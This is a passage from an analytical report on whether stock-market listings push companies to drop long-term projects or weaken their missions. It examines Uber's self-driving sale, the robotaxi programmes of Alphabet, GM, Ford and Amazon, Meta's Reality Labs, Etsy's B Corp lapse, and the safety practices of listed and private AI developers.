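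The change of chief executive isn't independent of the listing either. After Kalanick's departure, the board agreed to a large investment by SoftBank, committed Uber to list by 2019 and replaced its special shares with a system of one vote per share. Nobody at the listed Uber had the control that Kalanick had held as founder. The company was preparing for public shareholders about 18 months before it had any. Comparing Uber before and after its May 2019 listing would miss that preparation, just as Bernstein would have misread his patent data if he had ignored the decline that began two years before the typical listing.

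The pandemic explains Uber's cuts of May 2020 well. Airbnb, which was still private and whose business had also collapsed, laid off about a quarter of its staff that month and paused its projects in transport and television. Airbnb was not entirely free from market pressure, because it was planning to list and did so that December, but its cuts suggest that a private Uber would also have closed its incubator and AI Labs.

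The December sales are harder to explain this way. Uber was paying Aurora and Joby $475 million, so it wasn't desperate for cash, and vaccines were about to arrive. But the pandemic had also made future demand for rides less certain and made investors care more about when Uber would reach an adjusted profit. Lyft, Uber's main American rival, had listed two months before Uber and sold its own self-driving unit to a subsidiary of Toyota in 2021. Listing could explain why both companies gave up their self-driving units, but a belief that the technology would take too long would explain it equally well.

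### Uber also retreated while private

Uber had swapped difficult businesses for minority stakes in other companies several times before it listed.

| Business | Completed | Uber's status | New owner | Uber's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rides in China | 2016 | Private | Didi | Minority |
| Rides and meals in Russia and nearby countries | February 2018 | Private | Joint venture with Yandex | 38% |
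| Rides and meals in South-East Asia | March 2018 | Private | Grab | 30% |
| Jump bikes and scooters | May 2020 | Listed | Lime | Minority |
| Self-driving | January 2021 | Listed | Aurora | 26% |
| Air taxis | January 2021 | Listed | Joby | Minority |

Kalanick's decision to leave China is the most useful of these examples because he made it before Uber had a date for listing. Uber lost $1.1 billion there in 2015, more than twice what it later spent in a year on self-driving and air taxis. The private company had more money than most listed ones and still gave up one of its largest ambitions when the losses grew. South-East Asia cost Uber another $120 million in less than three months of 2018. Like the Aurora sale, all three deals were attractive because they moved heavy losses out of Uber's operating results while it kept a share of any later success.

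Giving up a country isn't quite the same as giving up a technology, though. Didi, Yandex and Grab offered the same product and were either beating Uber or holding it to an expensive draw, and Uber could judge its chances against them from years of data on fares and market share. Its chances in self-driving were much harder to judge, and the models in earlier sections predict that private owners will be more patient with such projects. The China sale shows that Uber's private owners disliked heavy losses, but not how long they would have paid for research. The two deals of 2018 are weaker evidence still, because by then Uber had committed to listing and was tidying its accounts.

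### What investors asked for

When the sale was announced, Chapman and Hull reported that SoftBank, the venture capital firm Benchmark and other investors had privately urged Uber for months to rethink its self-driving plans. This is the best direct evidence that investors influenced the sale. But SoftBank and Benchmark had both bought their shares while Uber was private, and they could have pushed for the same change without a listing. Benchmark had already helped force Kalanick out in 2017, before the listing. SoftBank had also invested in the self-driving unit itself, so it knew more about the project than an investor relying on Uber's quarterly results.

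The listing may still have made these investors more impatient. Venture investors eventually return money to their own backers, and they could sell Uber shares at any time once their restrictions on selling ended in late 2019. A listing can therefore make even old shareholders care more about the current price.

Khosrowshahi's pay gave him mixed incentives. Part of it depended on Uber's value staying above $120 billion for 90 days, far more than the $76 billion at which it listed. A safe, shrinking Uber was unlikely to reach that value, but he could have believed that either a successful robotaxi or steady profits would get it there. The board agreed to these terms while Uber was still private.

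The stock market's influence is clearer in 2022. In May that year Khosrowshahi wrote to employees just after meeting investors in New York and Boston, according to Quartz. He told them that Uber would treat hiring as a privilege and that investors now wanted to see free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and investment, rather than adjusted profit. Taylor (2022) quoted him as saying that Uber would have to "do more with less". Uber had just reported a quarterly loss of $5.9 billion, even though its revenue had more than doubled in a year. Most of the loss came from the falling value of its stakes in other companies, including Didi, Grab and Aurora. The swaps that gave Uber these stakes had kept losses out of its adjusted figures, but the stakes' fall in value added to its unadjusted loss.

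This memo shows a listed company changing its financial target within days of hearing from shareholders. It is weaker evidence about long-term projects, because Uber had few left to cut by 2022. It does not show that shareholders demanded the sale to Aurora. Share prices of unprofitable technology companies had also fallen sharply that spring, and many private companies got similar advice from their investors.

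### How much of this was the listing?

Without the listing, Uber would have had less money to spend on self-driving. It had $6.4 billion of cash at the end of 2018 and an operating loss of $3.0 billion a year, so its cash would have covered about two more years of losses. The listing and the sale of shares to PayPal brought in about $8.5 billion. A private Uber would have had to raise that money elsewhere, when investors were turning against unprofitable start-ups, or enter the pandemic with much less cash. Either way, it might have sold the self-driving unit sooner and on worse terms, which makes the financing view of listings plausible in Uber's case.

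However, the cost-cutting began before the pandemic, within months of the listing, while the shares were falling. Uber then publicly promised shareholders a profit by a set deadline, and the form of the sale helped it meet that deadline. Private investors could have applied the same pressure, but they would have found it harder to hold Khosrowshahi to a particular quarter.

The listing probably brought the sale forward and influenced its form more than it changed Uber's direction. Uber's private owners, including the investors who later wanted it out of self-driving, had already forced it out of China. Even as a private company, Uber would have had good reasons to look for a partner or buyer by 2021 or 2022, given its losses, a fatal crash and the pandemic. A founder with special shares might have kept the unit for another decade, but that would have been because of founder control, which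 Uber lost before it listed.

Nobody can check this by looking at Uber alone, because there is no private company identical to Uber in 2019 to compare it with, and because the possible causes made each other worse. The crash delayed the technology, the delay made it more expensive, and the expense mattered more once there was a deadline for profit. Uber's example is a good reason to expect that a newly listed company would probably sell an expensive project and keep a minority stake rather than close it outright. It gives little reason to expect that an AI lab would sell its main product or weaken its safety rules, since self-driving was not Uber's main product and did not limit how Uber ran its main product.

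### Profits and the return of the robotaxi

In 2023 Uber made its first annual operating profit as a listed company, $1.1 billion. In February 2024 it announced that it would buy back up to $7 billion of its own shares, and in August 2025 it added another $20 billion. The first buyback alone would have paid for self-driving and air taxis at the 2018 rate for 15 years. Uber could not have known in 2020 that it would have so much to spare, but if its owners could have waited four more years, it would not have needed to choose between those projects and its rides and deliveries business.

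Uber then returned to self-driving on a much larger scale. In August 2026 it planned to spend $10 billion to put 120,000 robotaxis on the road in 15 cities, according to TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026). Khosrowshahi said that strong cash flow from the core business made this possible. The plan comes to about $83,000 a vehicle, which suggests that most of the money will go to cars and operating them rather than research. Other companies develop the technology. Amazon-owned Zoox put its driverless vehicles on Uber's app for the first time in November, joining more than 30 other self-driving partners (Singh, 2026, *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*).

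This could be read as proof that the narrowing was temporary, or even wise. Rides and deliveries produced the money that now pays for robotaxis, while other companies bore the cost and risk of inventing them. Uber had already argued in 2019 that its main advantage would be its network, which could send a human driver wherever a self-driving car couldn't go, so on that reading it kept the part of its plan that it was good at. Two other well-funded developers, Argo AI and Cruise, have since shut down, so keeping its self-driving unit might not have given Uber robotaxis by 2026.

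Kalanick disagrees. In March 2025 he said that Uber had been second only to Waymo when it ended the programme and had probably been catching up, and that it would now be glad to have its own self-driving service. He has a personal interest in saying so, since the programme was his. Uber's falling valuation of the unit weakens his claim, as does its own expectation in 2019 that several rivals would reach the market first. But his argument doesn't depend entirely on whether Uber would have won, because even a decent in-house unit would have given it an alternative when negotiating with the companies whose cars it needs.

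The projects' results under their later owners don't clearly support either side. Aurora began running driverless trucks commercially in Texas in 2025, so its technology had some value, but that took more than four years and the technology still wasn't carrying Uber's passengers. Joby had not started a commercial service with its own aircraft by the end of 2025. If Uber had kept both projects, its shareholders would have paid for years of losses before any return, which is roughly what its critics in 2020 had feared.

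How much Uber loses by having sold its self-driving unit depends on how the robotaxi market develops. With about 30 developers of similar quality, Uber can play them off against each other and take a share of every fare. But Waymo and Zoox also have their own apps, and a developer that pulls well ahead could demand better terms, or leave Uber's network and undercut its prices. In 2019, Uber listed being undercut by a robotaxi developer among its risks. It still owned the self-driving unit then, which might have protected it.

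## Alphabet, Meta, General Motors and Etsy: the same pressure under different control

Uber's history can't show whether founder control would have saved its self-driving unit, but several other companies were building robotaxis in the same years. Their owners ranged from families with most of the votes to venture capitalists, and all the companies faced the same technical delays and doubts about profit.

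### Who kept paying for robotaxis

| Developer | Owner | Largest holders of the owner's votes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen | Ford family, 40%; Porsche SE, 53% | Closed in October 2022 |
| Cruise | General Motors (GM) | Nobody dominant | Lost its robotaxi funding in December 2024 |
| Zoox | Founders and venture investors, then Amazon | Nobody dominant at Amazon | Sold itself in 2020, still operating |
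| Waymo | Alphabet | The two founders, just over half | Still expanding in 2026 |

Ford pledged $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI in 2017. Volkswagen joined in 2020 with $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, worth $1.6 billion (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022). Each carmaker then owned about 39% of Argo (Lienert and White, 2022). They closed it in October 2022, when it had about 2,000 staff, although it had been considering a listing 18 months earlier.

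Ford expected to wait more than five years for any return and to spend billions more in the meantime. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, told analysts on Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022) that the industry had spent more than $100 billion and that no one had found a profitable business model at scale. He moved several hundred Argo engineers to driver-assistance features, which Ford could sell sooner in ordinary cars. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion but treated this as a special item, so it did not reduce adjusted profit, the measure Ford forecasts for investors.

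Ford had $32 billion in cash at the time, so it wasn't forced to stop. It also had some protection from shareholders, because the Ford family's special shares carry 40% of the votes. The board argues in Ford's *Notice of 2026 Virtual Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) that this shields the company from short-term market pressure. Other shareholders seem to value that protection less. According to New York State's comptroller, whose pension fund owns Ford shares, proposals to end the family's extra votes won on average 83% of the votes cast by independent shareholders between 2016 and 2024, but only 36% of all votes. The family may have agreed with Farley about Argo, in which case its votes would not have saved the project.

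Voting power is even more concentrated at Volkswagen. Porsche SE, the holding company of the Porsche and Piëch families, had 53.3% of the votes at the end of 2025 and the state of Lower Saxony had 20%, according to Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025*. Yet Volkswagen followed Ford out of Argo and took a €1.9 billion charge. It kept its plan for driverless vans in Hamburg and said it would pursue this with another partner, so it gave up a supplier more than the technology. By then, the chief executives who had made the Argo deal at the two companies had left.

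GM has one vote per share and no dominant shareholder, and it lasted two years longer than Ford. When Ford gave up, GM was increasing its investment in Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, Cruise stopped its service across the country and GM cut Cruise's budget. Mathews (2024) recalled that GM executives kept saying for more than a year that they were committed to Cruise. On 10 December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would no longer fund the robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to scale up and the growing competition.

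According to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*, GM had put $10 billion into Cruise and was spending about $2 billion a year on it, more than half of which it expected to save. GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, said that the company had talked to possible outside investors but that none of the options seemed best for the business and its shareholders.

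GM could have afforded to keep funding Cruise. In November 2023, the month after the accident, it announced a $10 billion share buyback, about as much as it ever invested in Cruise. Its shares outstanding fell 29%, from 1.39 billion in January 2023 to 995 million at the end of 2024, the latter figure from AutoInformed. Of the four companies, GM is the clearest example of a listed company returning money to shareholders while it cut funding for a long-term project. It is less clear that the shareholders were wrong. Argo had also looked for new backers and found none, so private investors had doubts about these projects too.

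Zoox had no public shareholders and ran out of money first. Venture investors had put in about $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon acquires autonomous vehicle startup Zoox in reported $1.2B deal* (2020), and valued the company at $3.2 billion in 2018. By early 2020 it was spending more than $30 million a month and expected its cash to last until July, according to deal documents that Nellis and Lee saw for Reuters. In April it cut about 10% of its staff and hired a bank to find a buyer, according to CleanTechnica's *Amazon Buying Zoox. Who Is Zoox?* (2020). In June Amazon agreed to pay $1.3 billion, 59% below the 2018 valuation. Cruise had offered $1.05 billion. In the model by Ferreira and colleagues, private owners can wait out a bad year unless they need cash, which Zoox did.

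Amazon has paid for Zoox ever since, although Amazon's shares carry one vote each and its founder, Jeff Bezos, owns only about a tenth of them. Amazon doesn't publish Zoox's losses, so shareholders can't easily campaign against them. Its profits also allow it to hide a robotaxi business in a way that Uber could not.

Waymo began inside Google in 2009. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, with Alphabet still the majority investor, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet put in $13 billion. The other $3 billion bought outsiders only about 2% of Waymo, so Alphabet could probably have managed without it. The round also gave Alphabet a valuation, set partly by outsiders, to show shareholders, who otherwise see only Waymo's losses.

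Waymo and Cruise also provide a little evidence about caution. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but did not open it to everyone in San Francisco until 2024. GM had planned for Cruise to earn $1 billion in revenue in 2025, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, and Cruise was expanding from city to city at the time of the accident. Such a target could push a company to expand before it is ready. However, the law firm that investigated for Cruise blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, mostly over what Cruise told regulators after the accident. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, is also listed, so if money explains the difference, having a patient parent mattered more than not having public shareholders.

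### Google's warning to its investors

Larry Page and Sergey Brin had told shareholders to expect projects like Waymo. Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, which Page wrote for the 2004 prospectus, promised that Google would not avoid risky projects because of short-term earnings pressure. It would fund, for example, a project with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars over the long term. Such a project earns $100 million on average, so a company that runs enough of them can expect to profit if each costs less than that. Patient shareholders could therefore accept this policy out of self-interest.

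The founders also refused to forecast earnings. They compared managers who chase short-term targets to "a dieter stepping on a scale every half hour". Alphabet still publishes no quarterly profit forecast, but it now forecasts its capital spending. Its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* put the 2026 figure at $175 billion to $185 billion.

To back up the promise, Google gave its insiders' shares ten votes each. After the listing, Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, held 37.6% of the votes, and executives and directors as a group held 61.4%. Google later created non-voting shares to pay staff in stock without weakening the founders' control. On the tenth anniversary of the listing, Fortune (2014) judged that Google was still the founders' company.

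The same letter was more modest than its reputation. Page expected to spend the vast majority of Google's resources on search and advertising. He also expected most projects to show some benefit within a year or two, although Waymo took more than ten years.

In 2015 Google reorganised itself as Alphabet and began to report the ventures furthest from its main business separately, as "Other Bets". Investors could now see that these lost more than $3 billion a year. Ruth Porat, the new finance chief, hired from the bank Morgan Stanley, held them to tighter budgets. Google Fiber, which sold fast internet connections, paused its expansion in 2016. Alphabet stopped funding Makani, which made energy-generating kites, in 2020, and closed Loon, which beamed internet access from balloons, in 2021. The founders held a majority of the votes throughout, but this evidently didn't stop Alphabet from cutting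 back these ventures.

In November 2022, three weeks after the end of Argo, the hedge fund TCI, which held a $6 billion stake in Alphabet, published a letter asking it to cut staff and reduce Waymo's losses dramatically. TCI cited Ford and Volkswagen's exit as a reason. Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and Waymo cut about 8% of its staff over the next few weeks. But Alphabet kept funding Waymo, and TCI couldn't outvote Page and Brin. TCI had a fair argument at the time, since two large carmakers with access to the technology had just decided that it wasn't worth the money, though Waymo's later valuation makes the advice look poor.

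Other Bets lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The loss equaled about 5% of Alphabet's operating profit of $40.58 billion that quarter (Xinhua, 2026, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*). Alphabet's shares still fell more than 10% in after-hours trading (Love and Alba, 2026, *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall*), but the large expense it now has to justify is AI. It has been pressing ventures other than Waymo to become independent start-ups (*Google Cloud, Gemini power Alphabet earnings as 'AI now driving real business'*, 2025). This resembles Uber's habit of swapping projects for minority stakes, though Alphabet does not need the cash.

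The 2004 letter also promised "Don't be evil". In 2018 Google removed the phrase from the opening of its code of conduct but kept it in the last line. This is a small sign of mission drift, which nobody could have forced on the two founders because they held a majority of the votes.

### Meta's headsets and the revolt of 2022

Mark Zuckerberg had more power over Facebook than Page and Brin had over Google, because he held most of the votes alone. In October 2021 he renamed the company Meta, after the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that he expected people to enter through headsets. Reality Labs, the division that makes the headsets, has lost more than $83 billion since 2020.

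| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss of Reality Labs ($ billion) | 6.6 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 16.1 | 17.7 | 19.2 |

Meta first reported the division separately in February 2022, and its shares fell 26% the next day. The headsets were only part of the bad news, because Meta also warned that new privacy settings on Apple's phones would cost it about $10 billion in advertising that year.

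On 24 October Brad Gerstner, who ran the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published a letter asking Meta to cut its staff costs by a fifth, reduce capital spending by at least $5 billion and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Two days later Meta forecast even larger losses at Reality Labs for 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter in a day. Gerstner could not have won a shareholder vote against Zuckerberg, who told investors that patience would be rewarded.

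In November Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs, or 13% of the staff, and ended work on Meta's video-calling devices and smartwatches. Another 10,000 job cuts followed in March 2023, in what he called the "year of efficiency". Meta had originally forecast costs of $96 billion to $101 billion for 2023 and spent $88 billion, although Reality Labs' loss rose by $2.4 billion. Gerstner got much of what he wanted on staff and buildings but nothing on the metaverse. Meta's shares still nearly tripled in 2023, which suggests that investors minded Reality Labs' losses less once the rest of the company was making more money.

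Zuckerberg made cuts even though nobody could remove him. He said he had hired too many people in the pandemic because he expected the boom in online shopping to last, and that is probably a large part of the reason. Revenue had just begun to fall for the first time. But the share price had also fallen by about three quarters from its peak. Meta pays its engineers largely in shares, so it had to give out many more of them to offer the same pay, or lose people. The fall had also cost Zuckerberg, who owned about 13% of the company, tens of billions of dollars. In the terms of the earlier worked example, special votes reduce the weight a founder puts on today's share price but don't eliminate it.

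The metaverse cuts came later, in January 2026, when Meta laid off about a tenth of Reality Labs' staff, closed several studios that made virtual-reality games, and shifted money towards smart glasses. Zuckerberg told investors that the division would lose about as much in 2026 as in 2025 and that losses would probably peak that year. He still had voting control, and the share price was far above its 2022 level. AI was taking a growing share of Meta's budget, and this did more to shrink the metaverse project than pressure from shareholders had.

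It isn't clear whether the money was well spent. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the smart glasses with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, so the division has a product that people want. But it has cost over $80 billion and hasn't yet paid off, so it could also be the kind of favourite project that Kim, Levit and Michaely's model predicts founders will cling to.

### Etsy and its certificate

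Etsy had a social purpose, but its main founder had left in 2011 and every share carried one vote. In 2012 the non-profit B Lab certified it as a B Corp, a company that meets standards for its treatment of workers, customers and the environment. When Etsy listed in April 2015, its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, included a letter in the prospectus. Quartz's *The Google founders’ 2004 IPO letter has imitators even today* observed that the letter followed Google's in form and content. Etsy also copied Google's refusal to forecast earnings, but not its ten-vote shares.

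Etsy went public at $16 a share and closed its first day at $30. By early 2017 the shares were trading at around $11. In May a small hedge fund, black-and-white Capital, disclosed a stake of about 2%, criticised Etsy's spending and asked the board to consider a sale. The same day, Etsy announced that it was cutting 80 jobs and replacing its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman, a director who had run Skype. Two larger investors, TPG and Dragoneer, soon disclosed a combined stake of about 8%. By the end of June the announced job cuts totalled roughly 22% of the workforce, and Silverman later broke up the team responsible for the company's social commitments.

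Etsy's certification lapsed at the end of 2017. B Lab required Delaware companies to become public benefit corporations to stay certified, and Silverman declined to convert Etsy, calling the process complicated and untested for an existing public company. The software firm Veeva became the first listed American company to convert, in 2021.

The listing made it harder in one respect for Etsy to convert to a public benefit corporation, because it would have needed the votes of thousands of shareholders who had bought in for other reasons. But conversion would not have been easy for a private company either, because Delaware required holders of 90% of the shares to agree until August 2015, when it lowered the threshold to two thirds. Dickerson had also known about B Lab's rule for years without acting on it. The activists didn't campaign against the certificate and didn't need to, because it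 would expire if a chief executive busy with other things did nothing.

Etsy's business did well afterwards. Sales on the site grew faster in 2018 than in 2017, and by the end of 2018 the share price had more than quadrupled from its level when the activists arrived. Sellers paid for some of this, since Etsy raised its commission from 3.5% to 5% in 2018. Etsy also kept some of its social purpose, and in 2019 it began to pay for carbon offsets for all its shipping. But it had lost an outside body that could judge whether it fell short, and after 2017 its social commitments depended on what Silverman and the board thought worthwhile.

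### Votes, cash and the choice of examples

The comparison between Meta and GM is the best evidence in this group that voting control matters. Reality Labs' 2022 loss equaled 47% of Meta's operating profit. Cruise's 2024 loss, $1.7 billion according to Quartz's *General Motors Company (GM) reports earnings*, equaled about 11% of GM's adjusted profit. Yet GM gave up on Cruise, while Meta spent more on Reality Labs. A board answerable to ordinary shareholders would probably not have let Reality Labs' losses keep rising through 2023.

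Ford and Volkswagen cast doubt on this as a general rule, since both had powerful families among their shareholders and both left Argo before GM left Cruise. The difference may be that Zuckerberg personally wanted the metaverse, whereas the Ford family had no such attachment to Argo.

Special voting rights also don't make up for a lack of money. The two founders of Snap, the maker of Snapchat, hold nearly all the votes, but the company has rarely made a profit. When its shares collapsed in 2022, it cut a fifth of its staff and dropped its camera drone, its games and its original shows. It kept the augmented-reality glasses that its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, cares most about. Amazon has plenty of cash and no special votes, and its robotaxis have survived. On this evidence, a rich core business seems to matter more to a long-term project than founder control, which mostly determines which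 projects are cut when money is tight.

Share prices had fallen at Etsy, Meta and Alphabet before investors wrote to them. TCI's letter to Alphabet and Gerstner's to Meta came within a month of each other, when technology shares were down generally, which suggests that the market influenced the timing as much as anything particular to either company. When a company's shares are rising, it can lose a lot of money on a side project before investors complain.

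These examples are misleading because they are all famous. Suppose that 200 listed companies each have one expensive long-term project, that founders control 100 of the companies and the rest are widely owned, and that half of each group keep their project. Founder control makes no difference here, but a writer looking for a contrast will choose a founder who kept a project and a widely owned company that dropped one, and will have 50 of each to choose from. People also judge these decisions by how the projects turned out. They cite Waymo as a triumph of patience because it worked, and if it had closed in 2023 they would cite it as a founders' hobby that TCI had been right to attack.

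The bias is worst for projects that never began. GM's $10 billion for Cruise and Reality Labs' losses are public because somebody approved the spending. If a chief executive without special voting rights sees what happened to Cruise and decides not to propose anything similar, there is no closure or loss to report, and no list of famous cases will include the decision.

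## AI developers that already answer to public shareholders

Waymo and Reality Labs are side projects that Alphabet and Meta fund with advertising revenue. Both companies now rely on AI to protect that revenue, while Zhipu and MiniMax have no other business. The concern at these four companies is less about narrowing their focus than about hasty releases, secrecy and weaker safety promises. Their private rivals changed in many of the same ways over the same years, so it is hard to attribute much of the change to shareholders.

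### Google DeepMind before and after ChatGPT

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014, ten years after its own listing. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a legal structure that would make them more independent, and Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Anyone at DeepMind who wants to delay a model therefore has to persuade Alphabet's executives. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, couldn't tell which body inside the company could halt a release without those executives' approval.

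Google was slow to release a chatbot at first, even though it had been on the stock market for 18 years when ChatGPT came out. Its researchers had built a chatbot called LaMDA by 2021, but executives refused to open it to the public, and two of its main developers left to found their own company. CNBC reported that in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI, a private company, released ChatGPT, Google's leaders told staff that they had to be more careful than a start-up because mistakes would damage Google's reputation. Google also had commercial reasons for caution, since a chatbot that invented facts could weaken the trust that search depends on, and a good one could replace searches that carry advertisements.

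Google dropped this caution within about three months of ChatGPT's release. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, but an advertisement for it contained a mistake about a space telescope. Alphabet's shares fell almost 8% in one day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later. Staff told Bloomberg that the manager in charge of AI principles had overruled her own team's warning that Bard wasn't ready. The fall in the share price may have added to the hurry, but Google had already started building Bard because it feared losing users to OpenAI and Microsoft.

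Alphabet's shares also fell more than 4% in a day in February 2024, after Google had to stop its Gemini model from generating pictures of people because many were historically absurd. Investors evidently punish embarrassing releases as well as late ones. Neither fall had much to do with danger to people outside the company, so the share price gives Google little reason to delay a model that works well but could help someone cause a catastrophe.

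Google also became more secretive. In February 2023 its head of AI told researchers that they could publish papers only after the work had gone into products, according to the Washington Post. Two years later the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. OpenAI, which was private, also withheld information in March 2023, when it left GPT-4's size and training data out of its report on the model and gave competition as one of the reasons.

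### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, after thousands of its staff protested a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in developing AI.

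This is a clear case of mission drift but a poor example of shareholder pressure. Alphabet published its quarterly results the same day, and its shares fell about 7% the next day, mainly because its cloud business had grown more slowly than expected and it planned to spend $75 billion on equipment that year. As with "Don't be evil", no investor could have forced the change on Page and Brin.

Google's rivals had already moved towards military work. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began to offer Claude to them through the software company Palantir. The Future of Life Institute found that all four companies gradually reversed earlier bans between 2024 and 2026. Only Google and Meta had public shareholders at the time, so competition for government contracts and a change in the political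 mood explain the shift better than a stock-market listing does.

### Meta and open weights

Meta gave away much of its AI research for a decade after it listed. In 2013 it set up a laboratory, FAIR, which published most of its work. From 2023 it also released the weights of its Llama models, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run them. Zuckerberg explained in 2024 that this didn't undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not sell access to its models. Shareholders had little to object to, since a free model mostly hurt rivals that did sell access.

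Mark Zuckerberg became more guarded in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly as they became more powerful. Three months later Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, but spared a new group building its strongest models. In November Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, announced that he was leaving to start a company. Meta seems to have narrowed the work of its research department, and LeCun's exit resembles the departures Bernstein found among inventors at newly listed firms.

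But Meta had been listed for 13 years by then, and it changed strategy just after falling behind. Developers had found Llama 4 disappointing in April 2025, and the private Chinese company DeepSeek was releasing strong open-weight models. A private company in Meta's position might well have done the same. Keeping weights closed can also be the more cautious choice, because a developer can't take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

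Meta's shares fell more than 10% in a day in April 2024, after Zuckerberg said AI spending would grow for years before it paid off. They fell about 11% in October 2025, when Meta forecast a further large increase and took a big one-off tax charge. Meta kept raising its AI spending after both falls. In January 2026 it forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, and the shares rose about 10% because advertising sales were growing fast. Investors seem to tolerate the cost of AI as long as the business that pays for it is doing well.

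### Safety grades of listed and private developers

The Future of Life Institute published its latest grades in July 2026, using evidence it gathered up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on areas including testing, safety plans, governance and openness. The scale runs from 0 points for an F to 4.0 for an A.

| Developer | Shares on 3 June 2026 | Score | Grade | Previous grade |
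|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Private | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Listed (Alphabet) | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Listed | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Listed | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Listed (Alibaba) | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | Private (SpaceX) | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Private | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | Private | 0.33 | F | None |

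The four listed developers average 1.27 and the five private ones 1.28. SpaceX listed nine days after the institute stopped gathering evidence, and Anthropic listed in November. Grouping the same scores by which companies had listed by December gives an average of 1.40 for listed developers and 1.03 for private ones, although the new averages reflect no change in safety practices. With so few companies, the result depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic is counted as listed or private.

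The comparison would be weak even with more companies. The developers differ in country, size and age, any of which could affect safety practices. Reviewers also depend heavily on what a company discloses. Three of the four listed developers answered the institute's questionnaire, compared with two of the five private ones, so a difference in scores might reflect only how open the companies are. Reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which not everyone would count as a measure of safety.

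Changes in a company's grade are more useful than the grade itself for judging the effect of a listing. Zhipu, the only developer that listed between the last two editions, slipped from D to D-. But the grades of OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek also fell while they were private, and Meta, which was already public, improved.

The institute's finding most relevant to pacing is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to stop development unilaterally if a model came close to a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had built a replacement. Two of the four companies were private at the time, so companies evidently can retreat from such promises without having public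 shareholders. However, Anthropic was preparing to list, which might have influenced its decision.

### Zhipu and MiniMax after January 2026

Zhipu and MiniMax make it easier to compare a company before and after listing, since both listed in January 2026 and do little except develop AI models. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own systems. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that a year later the company earned 86.5% by selling access over the internet, mostly for writing software. Total revenue rose fivefold to 954 million yuan, or about $142 million, while revenue from installations fell by a fifth.

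This is close to the opposite of Uber's narrowing, because Zhipu let its largest source of revenue shrink to build a newer one. The switch began before the listing. Zhipu's 2025 figures imply that internet access brought in about 30% of revenue in the second half of the year, up from 15% in the first.

Zhipu's research spending rose by 34% to 2.13 billion yuan, more than twice its revenue. That is in line with its plan to spend 70% of the money raised in the listing on research and development. Research spending was growing before the listing too, and CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) gives it as the main reason the company's loss widened to 4.72 billion yuan in 2025. Zhipu also accepted a fall in its gross margin from 50% in the first half of 2025 to 26% a year later, because selling access is less profitable per yuan of revenue than installations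 were. This suggests that its managers probably were not trying to make the next set of accounts look better.

Zhipu raised its prices after the listing. By late August it was charging about twice as much for access as at the start of the year, while its cost of processing each token, the small unit of text that models handle, had fallen by 80%. Its shares rose 16.2% on the day it released GLM-5.1 and raised prices by 8–17%, according to Investing.com's *Zhipu shares jump on second AI price hike this year*. But customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens as in January, and computing power was scarce, so a private company would probably have raised prices too. In August Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2. By then it was competing with Alibaba, ByteDance and the private start-up Moonshot, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI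 revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

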